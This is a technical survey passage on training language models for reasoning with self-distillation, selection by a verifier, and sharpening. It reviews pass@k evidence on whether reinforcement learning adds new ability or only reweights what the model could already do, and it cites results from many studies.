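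The conditioning formula shows what an ideal teacher would do. If its probabilities were exactly the student's probabilities given that the answer will be correct, Bayes' rule would make the ratio for each token equal to

P(correct | text including the token) / P(correct | text before the token).

A token that cut the chance of success from 60 to 20 per cent would have an advantage of ln(1/3), or −1.10, and a token that made no difference would have an advantage of zero. Training towards this teacher would lead to the filtered distribution. A real teacher has only some text in its prompt, and the experiments test how closely it approximates this one.

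Self-distillation uses the student's unaided attempts, so training covers the situations the model will meet and the mistakes it will make in use. STaR's rationalization instead trains on text that the model wrote after being shown the answer.

### SDPO: using a success from the same group

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), by Hübotter and colleagues, starts like GRPO by sampling a group of answers. If one of them is correct, SDPO puts it in the teacher's prompt as a sample solution and has the teacher score the failed attempts. The model wrote the solution itself, so the only outside information is the verifier's confirmation that it is correct.

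SDPO and an improved version of GRPO were compared on undergraduate science questions in four subjects and on a test of using software tools, with two models and five hours of training per run. On average, SDPO scored 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6. SDPO scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons, but about nine-tenths of its average lead came from chemistry, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0 per cent with SDPO and 56.7 with GRPO. In biology, SDPO was about three points worse for both models. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and in one chemistry example the GRPO model repeated the same calculation four times.

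Programming tasks also provide error messages and failed tests. On 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9 per cent before training, 41.2 after GRPO and 48.8 after SDPO. In a separate experiment, Hübotter and colleagues varied what the teacher's prompt contained. The first column of figures is the accuracy of the teacher when it writes its own programs, and the second is the student's after training:

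| Information in the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training (%) | Student after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A correct answer from the same group | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the attempt it is scoring | 39.3 | 44.5 |

A correct sample was more useful than error messages, and using both helped more than either alone. In the third row, the student ended well above the teacher's starting point. It could do so because the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so the teacher improves too. When the teacher's weights matched the student's at every step, training eventually became unstable.

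SDPO relies on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. It beat GRPO by a small margin on the smallest Qwen3 model and did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

SDPO also relies on finding successes. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew only one sample per prompt, so there was no successful answer to show the teacher, and SDPO's results dropped substantially. On a programming puzzle that their model could almost never solve, a variant of SDPO reached 0.6 per cent. Accuracy rose to 35.8 per cent when they had the model explain each failure in writing and keep a list of lessons for later prompts. The raw error messages evidently contained useful information that the teacher could not apply until the model had explained it.

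### SD-Zero and rejection sampling

SD-Zero needs even less information. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) give the teacher only the student's attempt and whether it was correct, in two phases:

1. The model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the program adds a sentence saying so and the model starts over. If it is right, the model rephrases it. The program keeps the revisions that end in a correct answer and fine-tunes the model on about 6,000 of these sequences, including the failed attempts.
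2. The fine-tuned model becomes the teacher. It scores each token of the student's new attempts, knowing whether each attempt succeeded, and the student trains towards those scores.

The first phase resembles TrajFusion, except that the mistakes are the model's own. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics and programming tests, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
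|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| SD-Zero, first phase only | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| SD-Zero, both phases | 60.3 | 51.5 |

SD-Zero beat rejection sampling by 6.0 and 4.8 points, but most of its improvement came from the first phase, which also fine-tunes on filtered samples. Its advantage over ordinary rejection sampling therefore comes largely from keeping the failed attempt in the text. The second phase mainly shortened answers, by about half. Without the first phase, it barely helped, because the untrained model was poor at revising. When told whether its first answer to a competition problem was right and given a second try, the untrained model gained only 1.1 points, compared with 5.0 after the first phase.

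He and colleagues gave each method the same questions and a similar number of generated answers, and they acknowledge that GRPO might improve with longer training. Even without it, GRPO scored higher than SD-Zero on held-out questions from the mathematics training set, by 2.5 points for Qwen and 1.6 for Olmo.

### Teachers with an outside solution

Zhao and colleagues' method, OPSD, puts a reference solution from the training data in the teacher's prompt. That solution may contain a step that the model would never have found, so an improvement could come from this new information. When the prompt instead contains one of the model's own successes, training can only reinforce what the model has already produced.

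Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested whether the solution itself matters. They replaced it with a worked solution to a different problem and told the teacher not to treat it as a hint. Here is the average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, in per cent:

| Model | Base model | Solution to the same problem | Solution to another problem |
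|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 |

The unrelated solution worked better than the right one. The students in these experiments ran with thinking switched off, so a likely explanation is that a worked example makes the teacher reason in a more careful style, which the student adopts.

Further tests on Qwen3-4B narrowed down which examples work:

| Teacher's information | Average accuracy (%) |
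|---|---|
| One algebra solution, the same for every problem | 28.5 |
| The same solution with an error that changes the answer | 29.6 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |
| Only the final answer to the problem | 15.3 |
| A worked solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Nothing beyond the problem | 0.8 |

A wrong solution helped as much as a right one, so the transfer of correct answers can't be the main cause here. The failures are harder to interpret. A teacher with no extra information should leave the student roughly where it started, but accuracy fell almost to zero. Answers were about three times as long after training with the 1 + 1 example as after training with the algebra solution. The training can evidently break a model's ability to finish an answer, so a low score doesn't show that the example lacked useful information. Ichihara and colleagues also trained only one model per condition,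 and each competition has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Other studies also found that giving a teacher more information does not reliably improve it. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared full solutions, bare answers and unrelated examples across five model settings, and found that adding detail did not steadily improve the student. One model that reasons at length got worse in every condition. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) started from points where a solution had gone wrong and compared continuations chosen with and without the reference solution. The reference raised the success rate from 57.4 to 63.1 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion weights, but made almost no difference at 4 billion and slightly lowered the rate at 8 billion.

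A well-informed teacher can also do harm. It doesn't need phrases that express doubt, so it gives them low probability, and the student learns to drop them. Kim, Luo and colleagues found that this can lower mathematical performance by up to 40 per cent (*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, 2026). The damage appeared on unfamiliar problems, where doubting a first attempt is useful.

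Some hybrids limit the teacher's influence. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) describes one in which the verifier decides whether an answer's tokens become more or less likely, and the teacher adjusts only the size of each token's change. In *I-SDPO*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the teacher only when every answer in a group is wrong, and switch to GRPO as soon as one is right.

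### Predicting the gain from the teacher's advantage

Since the teacher is the student with a longer prompt, a developer can measure how much the extra information helps before training. In *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) did this for six kinds of prompt on LiveCodeBench, including general advice, error messages and the model's own correct programs. For Qwen3-8B, the improvement after training was close to 1.49 times the teacher's initial lead over the student. If a prompt raised accuracy by 10 points, training would be expected to raise it by about 15. This linear relationship accounted for 95 per cent of the variation between prompts, and a similar one fitted four sizes of Qwen3 model.

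If the relationship holds, self-distillation mostly makes permanent what the model can already do with a better prompt. But the evidence is thin. Although the fit for Olmo-3-7B was even closer, at 99.6 per cent, the reported significance level corresponds to only three data points. The slope was also 0.66, less than half of Qwen's.

Hübotter and colleagues' figures for the same model and benchmark also fit the line poorly. Adding error messages to a correct sample raised the teacher's initial accuracy only from 42.4 to 42.5 per cent, yet the student finished nearly six points higher. The rule is even less likely to hold for outside solutions. A teacher with the reference solution in its prompt can copy it and score almost perfectly, but in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, giving the teacher a solution to a different problem produced a better student.

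## Training on unselected samples: Apple's simple self-distillation

Nearly every training method described so far uses some sign of which answers are good. When accuracy rises, some of the gain might come from training the model on its own text rather than from the selection. Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) left out the selection in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. Their method, simple self-distillation (SSD), samples one program for each of about 10,000 competition programming problems and fine-tunes the model on the results. They never ran the programs, and removed only empty responses and single-line stubs.

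If the samples came from the model's unaltered distribution, this training would change nothing on average. Fine-tuning on a token v moves the weights along the gradient of ln p(v), and v turns up with probability p(v), so the average update is

Σ p(v) ∇ ln p(v) = Σ ∇p(v) = ∇1 = 0.

A model's token probabilities always add up to one, so the updates from training on its own unselected samples cancel out on average. Simple self-distillation (SSD) avoids this by changing how the model picks tokens when it generates the training data.

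### Temperature and truncation

To apply a temperature T, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Truncation then removes unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues generated the training data with T = 1.6, k = 20 and p = 0.8, and tested the trained model at T = 0.9 with the same k and p.

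Apple's researchers argue that no single temperature suits a whole program. At some positions, which they call locks, only one token is right, such as the value after "if n ==". At others, called forks, several continuations could work, such as a loop or a recursive call at the start of a function. A temperature low enough to limit errors at locks makes the model try the same approach every time, and raising it to get variety at forks causes errors at locks.

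A small example shows how training could ease this conflict. Suppose that a lock has one right token with probability 0.9, and a fork has three workable options with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Each position also has ten wrong tokens at 0.01 each. The trained model has learned to match samples drawn at T = 1 with top-p = 0.8:

| Model and setting | Lock: right token | Fork: likeliest option | Fork: third option | Fork: wrong tokens |
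|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no changes | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Base model, T = 0.5, top-p = 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model, T = 2, top-p = 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Trained model, T = 2, top-p = 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0 |

In the base model, a high temperature raises the probability of wrong tokens before truncation can remove them. Training has already suppressed those tokens, so in the trained model the same temperature only spreads probability among the workable options. The experiments also usually used a training temperature above 1, which evens out the probabilities of those options further.

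### What the Apple experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, with ten samples per problem. They also looked for the best temperature for the base model, to find out whether better sampling settings alone could produce the gain. The results are in per cent:

| Model | Base pass@1, recommended settings | Base pass@1, best temperature | SSD pass@1 | Base pass@5 | SSD pass@5 |
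|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 43.5 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 35.7 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | not reported | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | not reported | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |

Tuning the temperature accounts for about 1 point of Qwen3-30B-Instruct's 13-point gain. The model gained 6.5 points on easy problems and 15.3 on hard ones, where pass@5 rose from 31.1 to 54.1 per cent. In all four Qwen models, pass@5 rose more than pass@1, so the training did not simply make the models repeat their most likely program. On an older set of 374 problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 8.5 points.

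The two Qwen "thinking" models gained much less than their "instruct" counterparts, just as models that reason at length gained little from steering.

Smaller models did worse on some other tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3 to 55.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 47.5 to 31.7 per cent on a test of shell scripting. Llama often answered AIME questions with a block of code instead of a number. The two 30B models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on most tests.

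Zhang and colleagues also tried training on deliberately bad data. They sampled at T = 2 without truncation, and about 62 per cent of the outputs contained no usable code. Many of the others began as a program and turned into a jumble of languages. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score still rose to 48.1 per cent after training on all of these outputs. That figure somewhat overstates the gain because it is the best of 100 combinations of training checkpoint and test temperature, but 62 of the 100 beat the base model. Correct programs are therefore very unlikely to be the main source of the gain.

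### How far the explanation goes

Zhang and colleagues calculated the exact chance of success in an artificial case with one fork and three locks on each successful path. The base model's best success rate was 8.3 per cent, at a temperature of 0.64. After SSD, the best rate was 13.8 per cent, at a temperature of 2.09. Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct were consistent with this result. The trained model put less probability on unlikely tokens, and raising the temperature gave it more options to choose from.

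They also prove that ordinary decoding, whatever the order of temperature, top-k and top-p, can only keep some number of the base model's top-ranked tokens and raise their probabilities to a single power. It therefore can't keep a useful low-ranked token without keeping every token above it, and it can't flatten the probabilities at forks while sharpening them at locks.

However, a model that matched its training samples perfectly would have the same limits. Sampling from it would be the same as truncating the base model's distribution at the training settings and then applying the test settings to what remained. In the table of locks and forks, this two-stage procedure would produce the last row without training. The artificial case also assumes a perfect match, so its improvement doesn't require training either. The temperature sweep used only the ordinary single pass, so it didn't test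 the two-stage procedure.

The experiment with bad data is harder still to explain this way. Without truncation during training, a model that perfectly matched its training data would behave at T = 0.9 like the base model at T = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Yet the best base-model result in the sweep was 43.5 per cent. Either the sweep missed a much better setting, or training changed something that the locks-and-forks account doesn't cover.

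### The sharpening theory

Truncation is itself a kind of selection, since it discards low-probability tokens. This helps if those tokens are mostly mistakes. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of training that uses the model's own ratings in place of a verifier.

They start from the observation that language models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. A self-reward is any score for an answer that comes from the model alone, such as the grade it gives the answer when asked, or how many of its other samples agree. Sharpening means shifting the model towards answers with a high self-reward. Sharpening can't add knowledge, because no information enters from outside, but it can make the model's knowledge easier to reach, because scoring a given answer may take far less computation than finding the answer with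 the best score.

The theorems use the simplest self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer. Even this can be hard to maximise. Suppose a model starts its answer with X 60 per cent of the time and with Y 40 per cent of the time. After X it chooses evenly among ten continuations, while after Y it always continues the same way. Picking the most likely token at each step leads to X and an answer with probability 0.06, but the most likely whole answer starts with Y and has probability 0.4.

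Let y* be the base model's most likely answer to a prompt. Huang and colleagues call a new model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y* a probability of at least 1 − δ on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this means writing y* at least 90 per cent of the time on at least 95 per cent of prompts. If the new model gives y* a probability above one half, picking its most likely token at each step always produces y*.

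The training method they analyse is rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the best of N answers to each of n prompts, with the self-reward as the score. It can only work if y* turns up among the samples, so the cost depends on a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y* | x).

If y* has a probability of 0.2 on every prompt, C is 5. Prompts where y* is unlikely dominate the average. For example, with two equally common prompts where y* has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, C is 501.

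The main guarantee, from Huang and colleagues, is that the fraction of prompts left unsharpened is at most a constant times

ln(|Π| / ρ) / (δn) + C / N*,

where |Π| is the number of models that the training could produce, ρ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and N = N* ln(2/δ). More prompts shrink the first term and more samples per prompt shrink the second. The total number of samples needed grows in proportion to C and to 1/ε², so halving the fraction of failures takes about four times as many. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the distribution of winning answers. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities can avoid the dependence on C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can avoid it, but only under extra assumptions about the model.

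The guarantee does not cover correctness. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and chose the most probable. This did better than picking the most likely token at each step in 24 of the 42 combinations of model and test, and worse in 18. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 11.8 per cent of its original value, because the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the working. For training, the researchers chose four combinations that had looked promising. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy rose by about 19 per cent of its original value on MATH, but by only 2 per cent on GSM8K.

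SSD is not sharpening in this strict sense, because its truncation shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely, but a training temperature above 1 makes the probabilities of the remaining tokens more even. Power sampling, which draws answers in proportion to a power of their probability, is closer to the theory and needs no training.

### When the model is confidently wrong

If a model gives a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent, perfect sharpening would make it give the wrong answer every time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied reinforcement learning with rewards based on a model's confidence or on the majority vote among its samples. Accuracy rose at first and later fell with every method. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched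 correctness.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) examined the cause by training with GRPO on majority-vote answers. The majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance collapsed, so the model was learning more and more from its own errors. Training remained stable when the researchers excluded the wrong majority answers, but identifying them requires the true answers, which this kind of training is supposed to do without.

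### How much selection adds

Apple's results show that a model can improve a great deal without selection. They don't show how much selection would have added, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on only the correct programs. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, varied the filter directly. They sampled programs from a lightly trained Qwen3-4B and built three training sets of 1,300 programs each. The model solved 20.4 per cent of new problems before this training, and the changes were:

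| Programs in the training set | Change in pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|
| Pass every test | +5.15 |
| Pass at least half the tests, but not all | +2.11 |
| Valid syntax, but fail at least one test | −0.10 |

Selection accounted for nearly all of the difference here. The last set is harsher than an unselected one because it contains no correct programs, so Zhou and colleagues varied the share of correct programs in a second experiment. The gain rose almost linearly with that share, from 1.89 points when a quarter were correct to 3.59 when half were and 7.39 when all were.

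Selection also mattered on long agent tasks. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own recorded attempts. The average score was 0.421 with filtering and 0.205 without, which was lower than the original model's score.

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) obtained a result closer to Apple's in *Don't Repeat Yourself*. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on five independent, unfiltered samples per problem changed pass@100 by only +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points on three programming tests. They then showed the model its earlier attempts, asked for a different solution each time, and removed those attempts from the prompt before training. Training on the resulting samples raised pass@100 by 10.8 to 12.5 points but lowered pass@1 by 2 to 6 points. Filtering these samples for correctness made relatively little difference compared with changing how the model generated them.

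Apple's recipe doesn't improve every model. In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated it for five rounds on a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, and pass@1 fell by 1.85 points. When they used standard sampling instead, pass@1 rose from 37.9 to 41.5 per cent, but the average number of structurally different correct programs among 64 samples fell from 12.8 to 8.5. Each result comes from a single training run.

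These studies differ in models, tasks and sampling settings, so they don't give a general figure for the value of selection. They do show that a fair test needs a control model trained on the same number of samples, drawn at random from the same model at the same settings, and given the same tuning at test time. The mix of problems should match too, because filtering removes the problems that the model never solves. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by using only training problems that all three filters covered, and training on fully correct programs still beat training on partly correct ones by 3.3 points.

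Without such a control, a gain from training on correct samples shows that the procedure works, but not that the samples' correctness mattered. If random samples produce the same gain, the verifier was unnecessary, and the improvement probably came from ability the model already had. If correct samples produce a larger gain, selecting them helped. The extra gain alone is not evidence of new ability, because training may only have made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

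## Comparing models over many attempts: the pass@k test

If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should find the same solutions given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the pass@k of base models and their trained versions, using up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

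### Models, tasks and results

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used five base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning had started from these models without any earlier fine-tuning on worked solutions. The problems ranged from GSM8K to the AIME competition. They also compared two pairs of programming models and one pair that answers questions about images, and found the same pattern in all three areas.

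On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, two other trained models began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others. The results are in per cent:

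| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. With three other reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on new problems was 69.2 to 69.7 per cent, slightly above the base model's. The drop in pass@256 therefore depends partly on the algorithm and on how long training lasts.

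### From the crossover to reweighting

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 per cent. If training raises the success rate to 60 per cent, pass@1 rises by 59 points, but pass@256 can rise by only 8. Reweighting therefore gives the trained model a large lead that shrinks as the number of attempts grows. If training instead taught the model to solve problems the base model can't, the lead would remain.

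Distillation from a stronger model did produce a lasting lead. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

The lists of solved problems also point to reweighting. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

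### How training loses problems

Reweighting explains why base models catch up with trained models, but not why they overtake them. Wu and colleagues showed that exact reweighting can't lower expected pass@k. Always giving the same correct answer to a problem doesn't lower it either, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of correct answers. The harm comes from using one network for every problem, since a habit that training strengthens on some problems displaces other habits elsewhere.

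For example, suppose a model uses approach A 70 per cent of the time and approach B 30 per cent of the time, whatever the problem. A always solves eight problems in ten, and B always solves the other two. Pass@1 is 62 per cent and pass@10 is 99 per cent. Training rewards A more often, so the model comes to use it 99 per cent of the time. Pass@1 rises to 79 per cent, but pass@10 falls to 82 per cent because ten attempts now rarely include B.

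Liu (2026) proves a general version in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. If each approach solves some problems that no other approach solves, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The base model overtakes the trained model at large k only if these losses include the hardest problems. Neither condition always holds. If one approach is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can shift to it without lowering any success rate. Liu also concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model solves, but the proof assumes a fixed set of approaches with fixed success rates, so it can't establish whether training creates new approaches.

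Much of ordinary training is spent on problems where pass@256 has no room to improve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, 256 attempts at that rate would almost certainly include a success. Further training on that problem can only narrow the range of the model's answers. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, their model's pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

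Making the trained model's output more random doesn't restore its ability to solve the problems it lost. Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. Entropy can be high even when every answer follows the same approach. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, cites a case in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6 to 78.5. That model had higher entropy than one trained with GRPO, but less variety in its solutions.

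Changes to the training objective can reduce the drop in pass@k at large k. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes the drop to the direction of the usual KL penalty, and reports that penalizing a model for dropping solutions gave better results than GRPO at both pass@1 and larger k. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO pushed a small model's success rates on individual GSM8K problems towards 0 or 1, while a different objective kept them spread out.

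### Which crossovers are statistically reliable

Two curves can cross by chance, especially since pass@k estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore counted a crossover only if the trained model was reliably ahead at some k and reliably behind at a larger one. Of nine publicly available trained models, only one passed, and narrowly, and none did after correcting for multiple tests. For the four models that came from Yue and colleagues' study, the curves all crossed, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but three of the crossings could have been noise.

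These failures are weak evidence that the crossovers were not real. With 1,000 problems, Yang's test would often miss a true loss of one or two points. The limit on answer length also affects the result, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 30.6 per cent of attempts and its trained version on 12.2 per cent, and their curves did not cross. The curves did cross when the limit was 32,000 tokens.

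Yang then ran a cleaner test with the longer limit, 1,060 competition problems and 128 attempts at each. The table gives the trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points:

| Trained model | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The crossovers for the two smaller models were reliable. Neither larger model showed a reliable loss, so reinforcement learning does not always make a model fall behind. However, four models that Yang trained with GRPO from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell behind at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

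Most hard problems became easier after training. The whole deficit came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems that the base model could solve and the trained model never did. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while the trained model solved one 105 times and the other not at all. On the problems that only the base model solved, the trained model kept reaching the same wrong answer, often one that the base model already tended to give. It failed on most of these problems even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct working.

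A few problems like these barely affect pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. But if the success rate on one problem falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts drops from 92 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

### Requiring sound reasoning as well

Allowing many attempts also rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random each time would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right answer in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. An attempt succeeds only if both the final answer and the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. The measure uses the usual pass@k estimator, but c counts only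 the attempts that meet both conditions.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. A language model with 8 billion weights judged each piece of reasoning several times. The base model caught up with or overtook the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts, under the stricter measure, which also requires correct reasoning.

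Training helped much less on the other three tests. On MATH-500 and AMC23, a set of easier competition problems, the base model reasoned its way to correct solutions within a few attempts, so the trained model had little room to improve. On Minerva, training brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva contains many physics problems, while the training data had only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

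They also explain how a reward for final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with probability β, and a share c of the model's attempts are sound. With large groups of attempts, GRPO gives them average advantages of

(1 − c)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −c(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is larger than β, training favours sound reasoning even though the verifier never examines it. If a flawed shortcut reaches the right answer just as often, training has no reason to prefer the sound method.

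Guessing can't account for all of Yue and colleagues' results. Base models also overtook trained ones on programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues checked some of the mathematics by hand. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, and to five of the six problems they could judge clearly in a similar selection from AIME 2024. These samples are small, but the opposing evidence is also limited, since it comes from one trained model and an automated judge. The judge makes mistakes and may have marked down the base model's less orderly solutions.

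### Rare successes and useful ones

Even a lead that lasts to 1,024 attempts doesn't prove that the base model lacked the ability, since no number of failures can rule out a very small success rate. The pass@k test can therefore show only what a model can do within a certain number of attempts.

A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts may also be of no practical use, because a user would need about 1,000 answers to get one success and a verifier to recognise it. If training raises the success rate to 60 per cent, the user needs fewer than two attempts on average and can often rely on the first answer. The solution was "already there" before training, but the model now finds it 600 times as often. When nobody can check the answers, the model may be useful only after such an increase.

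"Newly solved" can be just as misleading. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled 64 answers to each from the base model, and it solved all 29:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
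| Solved by the base model (%) | 23.5 | 60 | 78 | 91 | 97 | 100 |

The result supports reweighting, but the test was easy to pass. Du and colleagues counted a problem as unsolved if the model failed it once while always picking its most likely token. With ordinary sampling, the base model already solved these problems almost a quarter of the time. A harder test would start from problems that the base model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts.

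### The effect of earlier training

Whether reinforcement learning appears to widen or narrow what a model can do also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch and saved copies along the way. They applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies. For others, they followed the usual order and fine-tuned the copies on worked solutions to the same training questions before applying it.

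On GSM8K, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the saved copies, without fine-tuning, raised both. One early copy's pass@1 rose from about 2 per cent to 18 per cent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model how to solve the training questions, so reinforcement learning mostly refined those solutions. Without fine-tuning, the model had to find solutions for itself.

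However, from 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, the directly trained models did about as well at pass@1 and pass@32 as those that had gone through both stages. In the two-stage route, fine-tuning produced the gain in pass@32 before reinforcement learning began. The same final performance can therefore look like new ability or like reweighting, depending on which earlier model it is compared with.

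Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning, and their base models still overtook them, often after more than 32 attempts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning narrows a model only after fine-tuning. A base model that rarely finishes its answers can also make training seem to create more new ability than it does. In one of Yang's comparisons, the trained model stayed ahead through all 128 attempts, but its base model had failed to finish 78 per cent of its answers.

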